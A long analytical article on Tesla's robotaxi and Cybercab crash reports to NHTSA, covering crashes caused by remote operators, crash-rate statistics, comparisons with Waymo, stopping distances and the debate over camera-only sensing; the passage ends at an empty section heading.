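Some contacts may never reach the federal record. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describes a driverless ride in Austin that a passenger filmed in the summer of 2026. The car crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and drove through a set of plastic posts. If neither the posts nor the car was damaged, Tesla did not have to report the contact as a crash.

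### The causes of the first 17 crashes

Tesla's narratives describe the first 17 crashes, all of them in Austin with a safety monitor aboard.

| What happened | Crashes | What was involved | Tesla's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the stopped Tesla | 6 | SUV, car, pickup truck, city bus, pedicab, motor scooter | 0 mph |
| Another vehicle hit the slowly moving Tesla | 2 | SUV from behind, car reversing in a parking lot | 2 and 6 mph |
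| The Tesla touched a fixed object or parked vehicle under software control | 6 | Metal chain, electrical pole, two curbs, tow truck, trailer hitch | 1 to 18 mph |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into an object | 2 | Metal fence, construction barricade | 8 and 9 mph |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 | Dog, which ran away afterwards | 27 mph |

Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, sorts the same reports into eight crashes caused by others, seven contacts by the software and two by remote operators. The only difference is that he counts the dog among the software's contacts. He gives an average speed of 5.9 mph, but three faster crashes raise that average, and the median was 2 mph.

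The six crashes with a stopped Tesla are the easiest to judge. In July 2025, for example, an SUV waiting behind a Tesla at a red light crept forward into it. A city bus turning right scraped another Tesla with its front bicycle rack.

The crashes in which the software drove the car into something mostly happened in tight spaces. One Tesla came to a blocked alley and backed into a wooden pole. Two others clipped something with a side mirror, one the bed of a parked tow truck and the other a trailer hitch sticking out into the street. In one of the two curb contacts, the car was pulling over with a punctured tire, so it is weaker evidence of a driving error.

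The collision with a metal chain is more worrying because it happened again. A Model Y hit a chain at a parking lot entrance in Austin in September 2025, at 6 mph. Eight months later, another hit a chain across an entrance in Dallas at 5 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Waymo, Tesla's main competitor, recalled more than 1,200 driverless cars in 2025 over software that caused them to hit chains, gates and similar barriers.

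These narratives are Tesla's own accounts, and at least one later report contains a contradiction. In June 2026 an SUV reversed into the front of a Model Y in an Austin parking lot. The Model Y "came to a stop", according to the narrative, but its movement before the crash is listed as "Backing". The car was towed away, which makes this one of the more serious crashes in the record despite the low speed.

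### Who was hurt

Tesla classed 13 of the first 17 crashes as property damage only and two as having no reported injuries. The other two each caused a minor injury, one of which led to hospital treatment.

The hospital case happened in July 2025 in a right-turn lane with a yield sign. The Tesla stopped for cross traffic, then crept forward at up to 2 mph, and an SUV hit it from behind. The safety monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. The SUV driver was probably at fault, but a car that starts moving and then hesitates can mislead the driver behind. Electrek asks whether the software's caution contributes to such crashes.

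Tesla first reported that crash as property damage only. It added the injury and hospital treatment in December, about five months later, according to Claims Journal. Tesla could update the "unknown" injury field for the Cybercab's Philadelphia crash just as late.

The other injury also happened in July 2025, when a remote operator drove a Model Y into a fence. The car had no passengers, so the injured person was presumably the safety monitor. Both injuries occurred in July according to the narratives, although CBS News dates one to October. The only October crash was the one with the trailer hitch.

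Tesla also corrected some reports in ways that made the crashes appear less serious. The reports on the fence and the Austin chain first listed an air bag deployment and a tow, but Tesla later removed both.

At least six of the 17 trips had passengers aboard, none of whom reported an injury. Motorhead counts one more injury crash, in September 2026, which led to hospital treatment and was presumably the Dallas pothole crash. In the summer of 2026, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the robotaxi program had an "impeccable safety record". No serious injury is known, which partly supports his claim, but the robotaxis did hit poles, chains and curbs.

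### The five remote-operator crashes

Tesla told regulators that remote operators may drive a robotaxi only below 10 mph, to reposition it or recover it from a difficult spot, according to SelfDrivingCars360's *Tesla robotaxis tied to two collisions*. The speeds in these crashes were therefore low partly because of this limit and partly because of where the cars got stuck.

In July 2025, a Model Y stopped on the right side of an Austin street, and the software did not get it moving again. The narrative does not include the reason. The safety monitor asked for support, and a remote operator took control. The operator accelerated and turned left toward the opposite side of the street. The car went up the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.

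In January 2026, another Model Y was going straight along an Austin street when its safety monitor asked for help with navigation. Once the car had stopped, a remote operator took over and drove it straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site. The car hit the barricade at about 9 mph, scraping its front-left fender and tire.

Neither narrative explains why the operator failed to avoid the object. Electrek points to the general difficulties of driving over a cellular link, including delay, a limited view and no physical feel for the car. With a half-second delay, a car going 9 mph would travel more than 6 feet before the operator could react.

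It is also unclear how easily the safety monitors could have stopped the cars. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places a monitor behind the wheel in both crashes, but the narratives record only that one was present. Tesla's first Austin monitors sat in the passenger seat.

Lambert and the earlier Electrek report describe three later crashes, all with a Model Y:

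| Month in 2026 | Place | Why the operator was driving | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August | Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August | Austin | Not given; the car was in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | About 1 mph |

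All three crashes caused only property damage. The Dallas crash is the 0.40 mph collision that Loynds mentions, so it did not involve a Cybercab.

Tesla marked the driver as "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in the reports on these three crashes, but not in those on the fence and barricade crashes, where the operator appears only in the narrative. Motorhead notes that Tesla reported its automated driving system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, although a human was driving each car at the time.

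### How often do remote takeovers go wrong?

All five known remote interventions in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observed in July and Lambert and Loynds later repeated. Successful interventions leave no crash report, so these cases are almost no evidence of how risky an intervention is.

Electrek acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often remote takeovers end in a crash, because the company does not disclose how often its operators intervene. Five crashes would be one in ten takeovers if operators took control 50 times in total over the same period, but one in 10,000 if they did so 50,000 times. Motorhead's subtitle refers to remote operators "intervening 5 times", which mistakes the number of crashes for the number of takeovers.

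The reports do support a narrower criticism. In all five crashes the remote operator drove into something stationary, so no other moving vehicle was to blame. And remote operators were driving in three of the 24 driverless crashes, though they probably drove only a tiny share of the miles.

Motorhead puts the driverless fleet's total at nearly 2 million miles through September 2026. For remote driving to crash no more often per mile than the fleet as a whole, operators would have had to drive about 250,000 of those miles, which would take 25,000 hours even at 10 mph. That much driving is implausible for staff who move cars out of alleys and dead ends, so remote driving almost certainly has more crashes per mile.

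That still does not show that the operators drive badly, because they often take over after the software has failed, in places that would be hard for anyone. A fair test would compare takeovers with other ways of freeing a car from the same kind of spot, such as sending an employee to drive it out.

Waymo mostly avoids the problem by having its remote staff advise the software, which can reject the advice. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, the company wrote that it had not used remote driving. It has a tool that lets trained staff prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but it said it had never used the tool outside training.

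Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, as one would expect if their staff don't drive the cars. This doesn't show that remote advice is risk-free, because the software would still be at the controls in a crash that followed bad advice.

### What carries over to the Cybercab

The Model Y and the Cybercab probably share much of their driving software, and both rely on cameras. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opened the agency's review of a safety petition, groups them as "Tesla Robotaxi (Model Y and Cybercab)", but that doesn't prove they run the same software version. If they do, the Model Y's trouble with chains, poles and curbs is a reasonable guide to what the Cybercab may hit. The Cybercab that drove off a curb at 3 mph fits that pattern.

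The first 17 crashes are a poorer guide to the Cybercab's crashes than the later driverless ones, because a safety monitor was aboard each time. Monitors could ask for help and may have prevented other crashes. They were also the people most at risk of injury, since some of the cars had no passengers.

Three of the 17 crashes involved a side mirror. The Cybercab has no side mirrors, so it might fit through a gap where a Model Y would clip something. But a Tesla employee can climb into a stuck Model Y and drive it away, while a stuck Cybercab without manual controls depends more on its software and remote help. Motorhead includes a video that it describes as showing an Austin police officer talking to a Cybercab's remote operator.

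There is no evidence that a remote operator was driving in any of the eight Cybercab crashes. The five known crashes with a remote operator driving all involved Model Ys and happened before the Cybercab service began. Motorhead still counted five after the November data came out. If that count covers the Cybercab, the software was probably driving when the Cybercab crossed the sidewalk and came off the curb.

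Remote driving is also unlikely in the four crashes with a test driver, because the driver had a steering wheel and could move the car without help. The cars in Lehi (11 mph) and Philadelphia (53 mph) were going faster than Tesla's limit for remote operators. The car in the Austin test crash was going 5 mph, which is below the limit, and Tesla has withheld the narrative that would show whether it was being driven remotely.

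## Is eight crashes a lot?

Tesla has not published how far the Cybercabs have driven, so nobody outside the company can yet calculate their crash rate. Four driverless crashes would be a poor record over 100,000 miles and a good one over 3 million. The Cybercabs had almost certainly driven less than 2 million miles by the time of the crashes. The count is therefore not evidence that they are safer than human drivers, and it may be evidence that they are less safe.

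### Why a count needs miles

A fleet that drives more will have more crashes, even if it drives equally well. For June 2026, Waymo filed 46 monthly crash reports with NHTSA and Tesla filed two (Alvarez 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*). But Waymo had nearly 3,900 cars, while Tesla had fewer than 200 running without a driver. In late October, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*), although Tesla had overtaken it in Austin for one week. At that national ratio, if the two fleets were equally safe, Waymo would have about seven crashes for every one of Tesla's.

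Exposure is the amount of driving over which crashes are counted. Companies do not have to report their mileage or fleet size under the Standing General Order, and NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted its crash counts for either.

A crash rate for the driverless service should include only the four driverless crashes, because the other four happened with a test driver aboard. Test drivers may have prevented some crashes, and Tesla probably reported the test cars' crashes under rules that leave out minor ones. Tesla has not published the test cars' mileage either.

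### How far had the Cybercabs driven?

Tesla's published mileage totals cover all its robotaxis, so they give an upper limit on the Cybercab's mileage. In July, the company put its total driverless mileage at 380,000, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Electrek reported that the total had reached 1 million by 3 September. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results, gives a total of nearly 2 million miles (3.2 million km) by the end of that month.

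Tesla's driverless cars therefore covered about 1 million miles between 3 and 30 September, and the Cybercab drove an unknown part of that. Its share depends mostly on how many Cybercabs were in service. If each drove 100 miles a day for those 28 days, the 45 on the Texas register at launch would have covered 126,000 miles, and a fleet averaging 200 would have covered 560,000.

Some of the four crashes may have happened in early October, which would extend the period of driving by up to two weeks. Tesla has said its driverless mileage was growing at a double-digit rate each week. If it grew by 20% a week, the whole fleet would have driven about 1.9 million miles between the launch and mid-October, and the Cybercab would again account for only part of that total.

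Tesla gave a much larger figure on 2 December, saying that the Model Y and Cybercab had together passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. Even if it didn't, most of those miles came after the period that the November crash data cover. Dividing four crashes by 10 million miles would make the Cybercab look far safer than the evidence justifies.

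### What can four crashes show?

Even if the exact mileage were known, four crashes would give only a rough estimate of the underlying rate, because chance has a large effect on such a small count. A fleet that averages two crashes a month will sometimes have four in a month and sometimes none.

Statisticians usually model this with the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number of crashes is *m*, the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them is:

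P(*k*) = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

Four observed crashes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number anywhere from about 1.1 to 10.2. A fleet expected to have 1.1 crashes would have four or more only about 2.5% of the time, and a fleet expected to have 10.2 would have four or fewer about as rarely.

That range can be compared with Tesla's figures for human driving in North America, which TechRadar reported in February 2026 as one minor collision every 229,000 miles and one major collision every 699,000 miles. The table uses the figure for minor collisions.

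| Miles driven by the Cybercabs | Crashes expected at the human rate | What four crashes would show |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.4 | Worse than the human rate |
| 250,000 | 1.1 | Borderline |
| 500,000 | 2.2 | No clear difference |
| 1 million | 4.4 | No clear difference |
| 2.3 million | 10.0 | Borderline |
| 3 million | 13.1 | Better than the human rate |

The Cybercabs very likely drove less than 2.3 million miles, since all of Tesla's driverless cars together probably drove less than that between the launch and mid-October. The four crashes therefore can't show that the Cybercab does better than Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers. They would show that it does worse if the Cybercabs drove less than about 250,000 miles, but not if they drove more, and both are plausible.

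Tesla may have revised its benchmark since February. By mid-2026 its figure for major collisions was one every 660,000 miles, according to Particle News' *teslas fsd supervised fleet tops 10 billion miles hitting musks data target*. No newer figure for minor collisions is known. If that figure fell by the same proportion, to about 216,000 miles, the two borderline distances would become roughly 236,000 and 2.2 million miles, which makes little difference.

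A bigger problem is what counts as a collision. Few people would say they had been in one after hitting a pothole at 5 mph, and a driver who rolled off a curb at 3 mph might not either. Without those two crashes, the Cybercab would have two, and its record would be clearly worse than the human rate only if the cars had driven less than about 55,000 miles, which is below even the 126,000-mile estimate.

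### Do Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as humans?

The widely repeated claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as humans is based on data from the Model Y service, months before the Cybercab carried passengers. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) credits the crash rate to Electrek, so the news reports that repeat it do not independently confirm it.

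Tesla had reported 14 crashes by mid-January 2026, and its robotaxis had driven an estimated 800,000 miles, which is one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would be about 3.5 collisions over the same 800,000 miles.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Fourteen crashes are consistent with an expected number of about 7.7 to 23.5, or 2.2 to 6.7 times the human rate. The comparison's weaker points are the mileage and whether the two crash counts measure the same thing.

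**The mileage** is extrapolated from about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, as Gioino (2026) explains in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*. Paid miles leave out driving between passengers, so the true total could be higher. But Tesla's paid mileage appears to include the San Francisco Bay Area, where human drivers supervise the cars, so the Austin total could be lower. The fleet would have needed to drive 3.2 million miles, four times the estimate, to match the human crash rate. That much unpaid driving is implausible, although 1.8 million miles would be enough to make the result inconclusive.

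Others caused eight of the first 17 crashes in Tesla's Model Y record. Removing those crashes only from the robotaxi's count, in order to judge the software, would make the robotaxi look better than it is. Human drivers also get rear-ended at red lights, and Tesla's human benchmark presumably includes those collisions.

The most serious weakness in the claim is how minor contacts are counted. In about half of the first 17 crashes, the Tesla was going 2 mph or less, and a human who brushed a trailer hitch at that speed might never report it. Tesla has to report such contacts by its robotaxis, but its human benchmark may leave many of them out, even if it comes from the cars' sensors rather than drivers' reports. If only eight of the 14 crashes would have counted as minor collisions for a human, the difference between robotaxis and human drivers would no longer be statistically clear.

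Gioino also gives a harsher comparison, in which the robotaxis crash eight times as often as humans. It assumes that humans crash once every 500,000 miles, a figure she attributes to NHTSA. That is close to the national rate for crashes reported to the police, so the comparison counts minor robotaxi crashes but leaves out many minor human ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that 78% of automated vehicles' crashes were too minor for a police report. If the same share applies to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would remain, too few to show a difference from the 1.6 expected at the human rate.

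The Model Y service probably had more reported crashes per mile than Tesla's human benchmark, but the factor of four is unreliable and the factor of eight is even less reliable. However, a safety monitor was aboard in all 14 crashes. Using an earlier version of the estimate, one crash every 55,000 miles, Electrek made a fairly strong case that this rate was far too high for a car with a monitor.

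### What do the newer Model Y figures show?

Tesla's fully driverless cars have crashed less often per mile than the supervised service did. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes through September 2026, or about one every 83,000 miles. That is nearly three times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.1 times. The objection about minor contacts applies to this figure too.

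Robotaxis seem to have crashed less often per mile in September than in August, although Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Tesla's robotaxis had nine crashes in August and drove about 620,000 driverless miles between late July and 3 September, or roughly one crash every 70,000 miles. In September they had six crashes in about 1 million miles, or one every 167,000.

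Those six might not include the Cybercab's crashes. If the Cybercab's four were not counted among them, the rate would be about one crash every 100,000 miles, still better than in August. Late reports could reduce that improvement, and with so few crashes, some of it may be luck.

### The case for Tesla

Tesla's defenders put more weight on who caused a crash and how serious it was. Smart Cities Dive quotes the company as claiming "zero notable incidents" and saying that any reports involved other vehicles hitting its stationary cars. The claim of "zero notable incidents" is defensible if "notable" means a serious injury. The claim about stationary cars was already wrong when Tesla made it in July, because a remote operator had driven a driverless Model Y into a tree stump in Houston in May.

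Alvarez makes a more careful case, based on Tesla's two monthly reports for June. In Austin, an SUV changing lanes hit another car and then a Model Y waiting at a red light. In Dallas, a parked vehicle reversed into a Model Y parked in an alley. Both robotaxis were empty, and nobody was hurt. An attentive human driver in either robotaxi probably could not have avoided the crash.

Alvarez's headline says that Tesla's robotaxis caused no crashes in a month, which is more than the two reports show. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes in June. Alvarez counted only Tesla's monthly reports, and the third crash was probably the one in an Austin parking lot, which required a five-day report because it ended with a tow.

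A month without a collision would also be weak evidence of safety for so small a fleet. If the driverless cars covered 100,000 miles in June, human drivers at Tesla's benchmark rate would have had about a 65% chance of driving that far without a collision.

None of the Cybercab's four driverless crashes led to a reported injury, which is the strongest point in its favor. But even with none observed, the expected number of injury crashes could be as high as 3.7 at the same 95% confidence. Even if the Cybercab had driven 1 million miles, its true rate could be as high as one injury crash every 270,000 miles. It would need to drive many more miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is low.

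### How does Waymo compare?

Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers, and injuries matter more than scrapes. It had completed 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive, and reported 94% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Smart Cities Dive may have left out the word "serious", in which case the 94% covers only crashes that caused a serious injury. Gioino reports that at 127 million miles, Waymo's reductions were 80% for crashes that caused any injury and 91% for those that caused a serious one. A rise to 94% within months would be surprising from 80% but not from 91%.

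The company matches its human benchmark to its own driving in several ways:

- **Place:** It uses human crashes from the cities where it operates, since a national average includes a great deal of quieter driving.
- **Road type:** It compares city streets with city streets, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile.
- **Severity:** It compares injury crashes with injury crashes, so a scraped bumper in a robotaxi does not count against a human's hospital visit.

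The "four times" claim compares every reported contact in Austin with an average for North America, without any of this matching. Waymo calculates its own figures and has an interest in choosing a favorable benchmark, but it publishes the mileage that outsiders need to check its calculations, including 6.34 million miles in Austin through September 2025.

Tesla and Waymo both report driverless crashes under the same federal order, so their reports can also be roughly compared. Waymo submitted 46 monthly reports for June and 22 five-day reports in July, 68 in total. It had been driving around 15 million miles a month, judging by the two totals above. That gives roughly 4.5 reports per million miles, compared with 12 for Tesla's driverless fleet through September.

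The Waymo figure is an estimate, because some of the five-day reports may concern July crashes and Waymo's exact June mileage is unknown. But the two rates would be equal only if Waymo had driven less than 6 million miles in June, so Tesla's driverless cars almost certainly have more reported crashes per mile than Waymo's.

If the Cybercab alone had four crashes in 500,000 miles, its rate would be eight per million miles. If it had four in 1 million miles, its rate would be close to Waymo's. Four crashes are too few for either rate to prove much.

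### Are these the usual kinds of crash?

Two of the Cybercab's four driverless crashes are types common among automated cars, but the one on the sidewalk is unusual. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an NHTSA study presented in January, offers the best comparison. It covers 1,493 crashes of automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. The percentages below are for the 1,437 crashes that involved light vehicles, such as cars and SUVs.

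| Crash type | Share | Cybercab crash that probably fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% | Another vehicle hit the Cybercab from behind |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 21% | None known |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 20% | Another car hit the Cybercab in a parking lot |
| Single vehicle, forward impact | 10% | The Cybercab hit a pothole |
| Driving off the road | 2% | The Cybercab crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb |
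| All other types | 16% | None known |

In 97% of the rear-end crashes, the other vehicle hit the automated one. Automated cars without a safety driver were already stopped in 78% of the crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended them. Across all crash types, the automated vehicle was stopped in about 60% of crashes. A Cybercab hit from behind has therefore had the most common kind of robotaxi crash. The parking-lot crash is also a common type if the other car was reversing.

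The other two crashes involved no other vehicle, as far as is known. About 12% of the crashes in the study were single-vehicle forward impacts or road departures. If the Cybercab had the same mix, there would be about a 7% chance that two or more of its four crashes were of those types. The car might therefore make more mistakes of its own than other automated vehicles do, but four crashes are too few to be sure.

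The Model Y record supports the same conclusion with more cases. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* compares Tesla with Waymo because another road user hit the robotaxi in most of the other newly published crashes, though that was only eight out of 15.

Part of the difference comes from a change in the reporting rules. Nearly all the crashes in NHTSA's study happened before the $1,000 damage threshold took effect in June 2025. Tesla's newer record leaves out most minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi, but still includes slight contacts with poles and curbs. Crashes caused by the robotaxi's own mistakes would therefore make up a larger share of the record even if it had driven as well as the earlier cars.

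### What does a crash count leave out?

Crash records leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. In November 2026 the British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson described such a ride in his *Sunday Times* column. According to Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, he had booked two Cybercabs in Texas. The first stopped around the corner from the pickup point and stayed there, while its onboard assistant said it was moving.

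The second drove normally at first. Then, by Clarkson's account, it ran red lights, braked hard for obstacles that weren't there, and struggled when an autonomous shopping cart crossed its path. It didn't stop at his destination. It gave him a message that it was looking for a safe place to pull over, but passed several places he thought were suitable. He wrote that he was worried for about ten minutes.

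Potter stresses that this was one passenger's ride. Clarkson may have misjudged a light that changed as the car entered the junction, and the car may have detected something he didn't see. His column cannot show how often Cybercabs run red lights. But if his account is right, the car ran a red light, which is much more dangerous than rolling off a curb at 3 mph, and Tesla had no crash to report.

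The sudden braking could also matter for the crash count. If a Cybercab brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and is hit from behind, the crash may appear in the federal data as an ordinary rear-end collision.

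## Do the crashes show a problem at higher speeds?

The eight crashes do not show that the Cybercab drives worse at higher speeds. Only one is known to have happened above 11 mph, and the public data do not show who caused it. Better evidence of a problem is that Tesla was still keeping its driverless cars off Austin's highways in September 2026, and that NHTSA has found that Tesla's driver-assistance software can fail to notice when glare or dust has impaired its cameras.

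### Electrek's argument

Electrek's 16 November report called speed the "biggest limitation" of Tesla's self-driving program, according to the opening that AutoSpies reposted. None of the four crashes in driverless service happened above 5 mph, while a Cybercab with a test driver crashed at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Tesla had kept the driverless service off highways. This suggests that Tesla trusts its software to drive alone only on slower roads, and that the Philadelphia crash shows why.

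AutoPro goes further and says that driverless Cybercabs operate only at very low speeds, but this confuses crash speed with normal driving speed. One of Tesla's Model Y robotaxis was going about 29 mph when it hit a pothole in Dallas, and a Cybercab crossing Austin on ordinary streets presumably drives at least that fast.

### How much difference does speed make?

A car's stopping distance has two parts: the distance it covers before the brakes come on, and the distance it covers while braking. For a speed *v*, a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*, the total is:

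*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

The table assumes a one-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total | Kinetic energy compared with 5 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 2.2 m | 0.4 m | 2.6 m | 1 |
| 11 mph | 4.9 m | 1.7 m | 6.6 m | 5 times |
| 29 mph | 13.0 m | 12.0 m | 25.0 m | 34 times |
| 53 mph | 23.7 m | 40.1 m | 63.8 m | 112 times |

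At 5 mph, a car can stop within its own length. At 53 mph it needs about 64 m, so the software has to recognize a stopped car from much farther away, when it looks much smaller in the camera image. Software may react faster than a person, but even with no delay the car would need 40 m.

Braking distance and kinetic energy both grow with the square of speed. The Cybercab had 112 times as much kinetic energy at the higher of the two speeds, but that ratio doesn't measure how much worse the Philadelphia crash was, because the difference in speed between the two cars is unknown.

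Electrek is therefore right that speed matters. A mistake that scrapes a bumper in a parking lot could kill someone on a highway.

### Do the crash data support the argument?

The contrast between the slow driverless crashes and the fast supervised one is weaker than it looks. Tesla's test cars used highways, and if the driverless cars never did, only the test cars could have crashed on one.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies of its supervised driving software, separates results by road class because traffic and typical speeds differ between roads. Tesla also warns that drivers choose when to switch the software on, which can skew a comparison with manual driving.

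The reporting rules also exaggerate the contrast, because they probably left out minor test-driver crashes. A highway crash is more likely than a parking-lot scrape to involve an air bag, a tow truck or a hospital visit. The test-driver group would therefore tend to contain faster crashes even if the software drove equally well at every speed.

Slow crashes are also normal for automated cars. In NHTSA's study, the automated cars were stopped in most of the crashes, so the driverless Cybercabs' low speeds do not distinguish Tesla from its competitors.

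AutoPro calls all four test-driver crashes high-speed, but two happened at 5 and 11 mph. The 5 mph crash is the only crash known to have led to hospital treatment.

A crash can involve high speeds even when the Cybercab's recorded speed is low, because that figure doesn't include the speed of the vehicle that hit it. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two ordinary Teslas that stopped on freeways before the impacts. The federal data could list a crash like that with a Tesla speed of 0 mph, although stopping in fast freeway traffic is a serious failure.

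### What can the 53 mph crash show?

The Philadelphia crash shows that Tesla tests the Cybercab at highway speeds and that having a test driver aboard did not prevent a collision, but not that the software caused the collision. The other driver may have swerved into the Cybercab, or the test driver may have taken over and made the mistake.

At 53 mph, the 30-second reporting window covers about 700 m of driving, so the software could have been off well before the impact.

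One crash is also too few to estimate a rate. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. With one crash, the test cars would be clearly worse than that only if they had driven fewer than about 6,000 highway miles, and clearly better only if they had driven more than about 1.3 million.

A dozen test cars, each driving 100 highway miles a day, would reach 6,000 miles in five days. But the benchmark covers all kinds of road, and human drivers have fewer collisions per mile on highways, so the thresholds for highway driving would be higher. Without Tesla's highway mileage, it is impossible to tell from the crash whether the software is better or worse than a human driver.

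### Are the driverless cars still barred from highways?

In September 2026, a Cybercab took 70 minutes to make a trip that normally takes about 10. The passenger was going from 99 Ranch Market to the Domain, a shopping district, both in north Austin. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that the car went far south through East Austin instead of taking the highway.

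Lambert presents the trip as an example of how avoiding highways makes trips longer, but that was probably only part of the reason this one was so long. Riders say the robotaxis also avoid street-level railroad crossings. The Cybercab drove alongside a commuter rail line until it reached a bridge over the tracks. If it had used a street-level crossing, it could probably have taken a much shorter route without going near a highway.

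Reports from earlier in the summer conflict on whether the cars could use highways. Tesla North's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxis Hit All of Austin in Massive Expansion* (2026) reported in June that the larger driverless area allowed travel on major highways, including Interstate 35. But Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Freeway Access May Be Coming to Texas Cities* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, relayed unconfirmed claims from Tesla staff in August that freeway access was still to come. Lambert also reported in September that the cars avoided two of Austin's main highways, MoPac and US-183. Tesla North may have assumed that the cars could use every road inside the new boundary.

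The restriction probably still held in early December, though there is no direct confirmation. On 2 December, Kothari reported that Tesla was extending its Austin service to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park and would start Cybercab rides in Miami on 10 December. He did not mention highway access, which Tesla would have had good reason to advertise because it would make trips from those suburbs much faster.

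The restriction is better evidence for Electrek's argument than the crashes are, because it reflects Tesla's decision about where its cars should drive without a human. But it does not show that the software crashes more often on highways. A car that stops in a fast lane is more dangerous than one that stops on a side street, and Tesla's remote operators are allowed to drive the cars only below 10 mph. Tesla could therefore have good reason to wait even if its software rarely made mistakes on highways.

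*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes Waymo's driverless service on freeways in California and Arizona. A California regulator approved Waymo's cars for freeway driving in March 2024, and the company worked with the state's highway patrol on how they should operate there. Waymo's service shows that driverless freeway travel is possible, but its cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras.

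### Why did the cars stop at 11 p.m.?

Tesla has since dropped its 11 p.m. limit on Cybercab rides. Darkness, which Loynds suggests was the reason for the limit, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The sun set in Austin before 8 p.m. in early September and at about 7 p.m. by mid-October, so the Cybercabs were driving in the dark for three or four hours each evening. Tesla may have had other reasons, such as staffing, charging or the greater number of drunk drivers and pedestrians late at night.

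The November crash data end too early to show any effect of the longer hours.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

A camera records light, and software has to work out distances from the images. Radar and lidar measure distance more directly, by sending out a signal and timing its reflection.

| Sensor | How it finds distance | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Software estimates it from images | Glare, fog, dust or poor light can hide an object |
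| Radar | Times reflected radio waves | Gives a coarser picture, so it may not separate a stopped car from other metal objects |
| Lidar | Times reflected laser pulses | Fog, dust and heavy rain scatter the light |

Radar can also use the change in frequency of the reflected waves to measure how fast an object is approaching. It works well in fog and dust, so it is a useful backup for cameras at higher speeds.

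Elon Musk argues that using several types of sensor can make a car less safe than relying on one, because conflicting readings confuse the system, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026). Tesla fitted its own high-precision radar to some Model S and Model X cars, but dropped it on the grounds that it added more noise than useful information. The article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information, so it is a weak source for the details.

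The conflict Musk describes is a real engineering problem. If the radar detects an obstacle and the cameras show a clear road, the software has to choose between braking for nothing and risking a crash. But the disagreement warns that one sensor may be wrong, and the car can slow down while it gathers more information. A camera-only car has to use the unreliable images themselves to detect that its view is poor.

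Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls Tesla's system "essentially blind" in glare, fog or dust. That is probably too strong, since these conditions range from a light haze to a complete loss of view.

Tesla's own engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, but Musk overruled them, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which retells an Electrek report. Musk later acknowledged in private messages that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but he maintained that no radar on the market was good enough. 快科技 notes that high-resolution radar has since become common, which weakens that objection.

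Poor visibility is more dangerous at higher speeds. Suppose fog hides a stopped car until a Cybercab is 40 m away. Under the assumptions in the stopping-distance table, the Cybercab could stop in time if it were going just under 40 mph. If it were going 53 mph, it would hit the car at about 41 mph. A camera-only car can avoid this by slowing down in fog, but only if it detects that its cameras can't see far enough.

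### What has NHTSA found about poor visibility?

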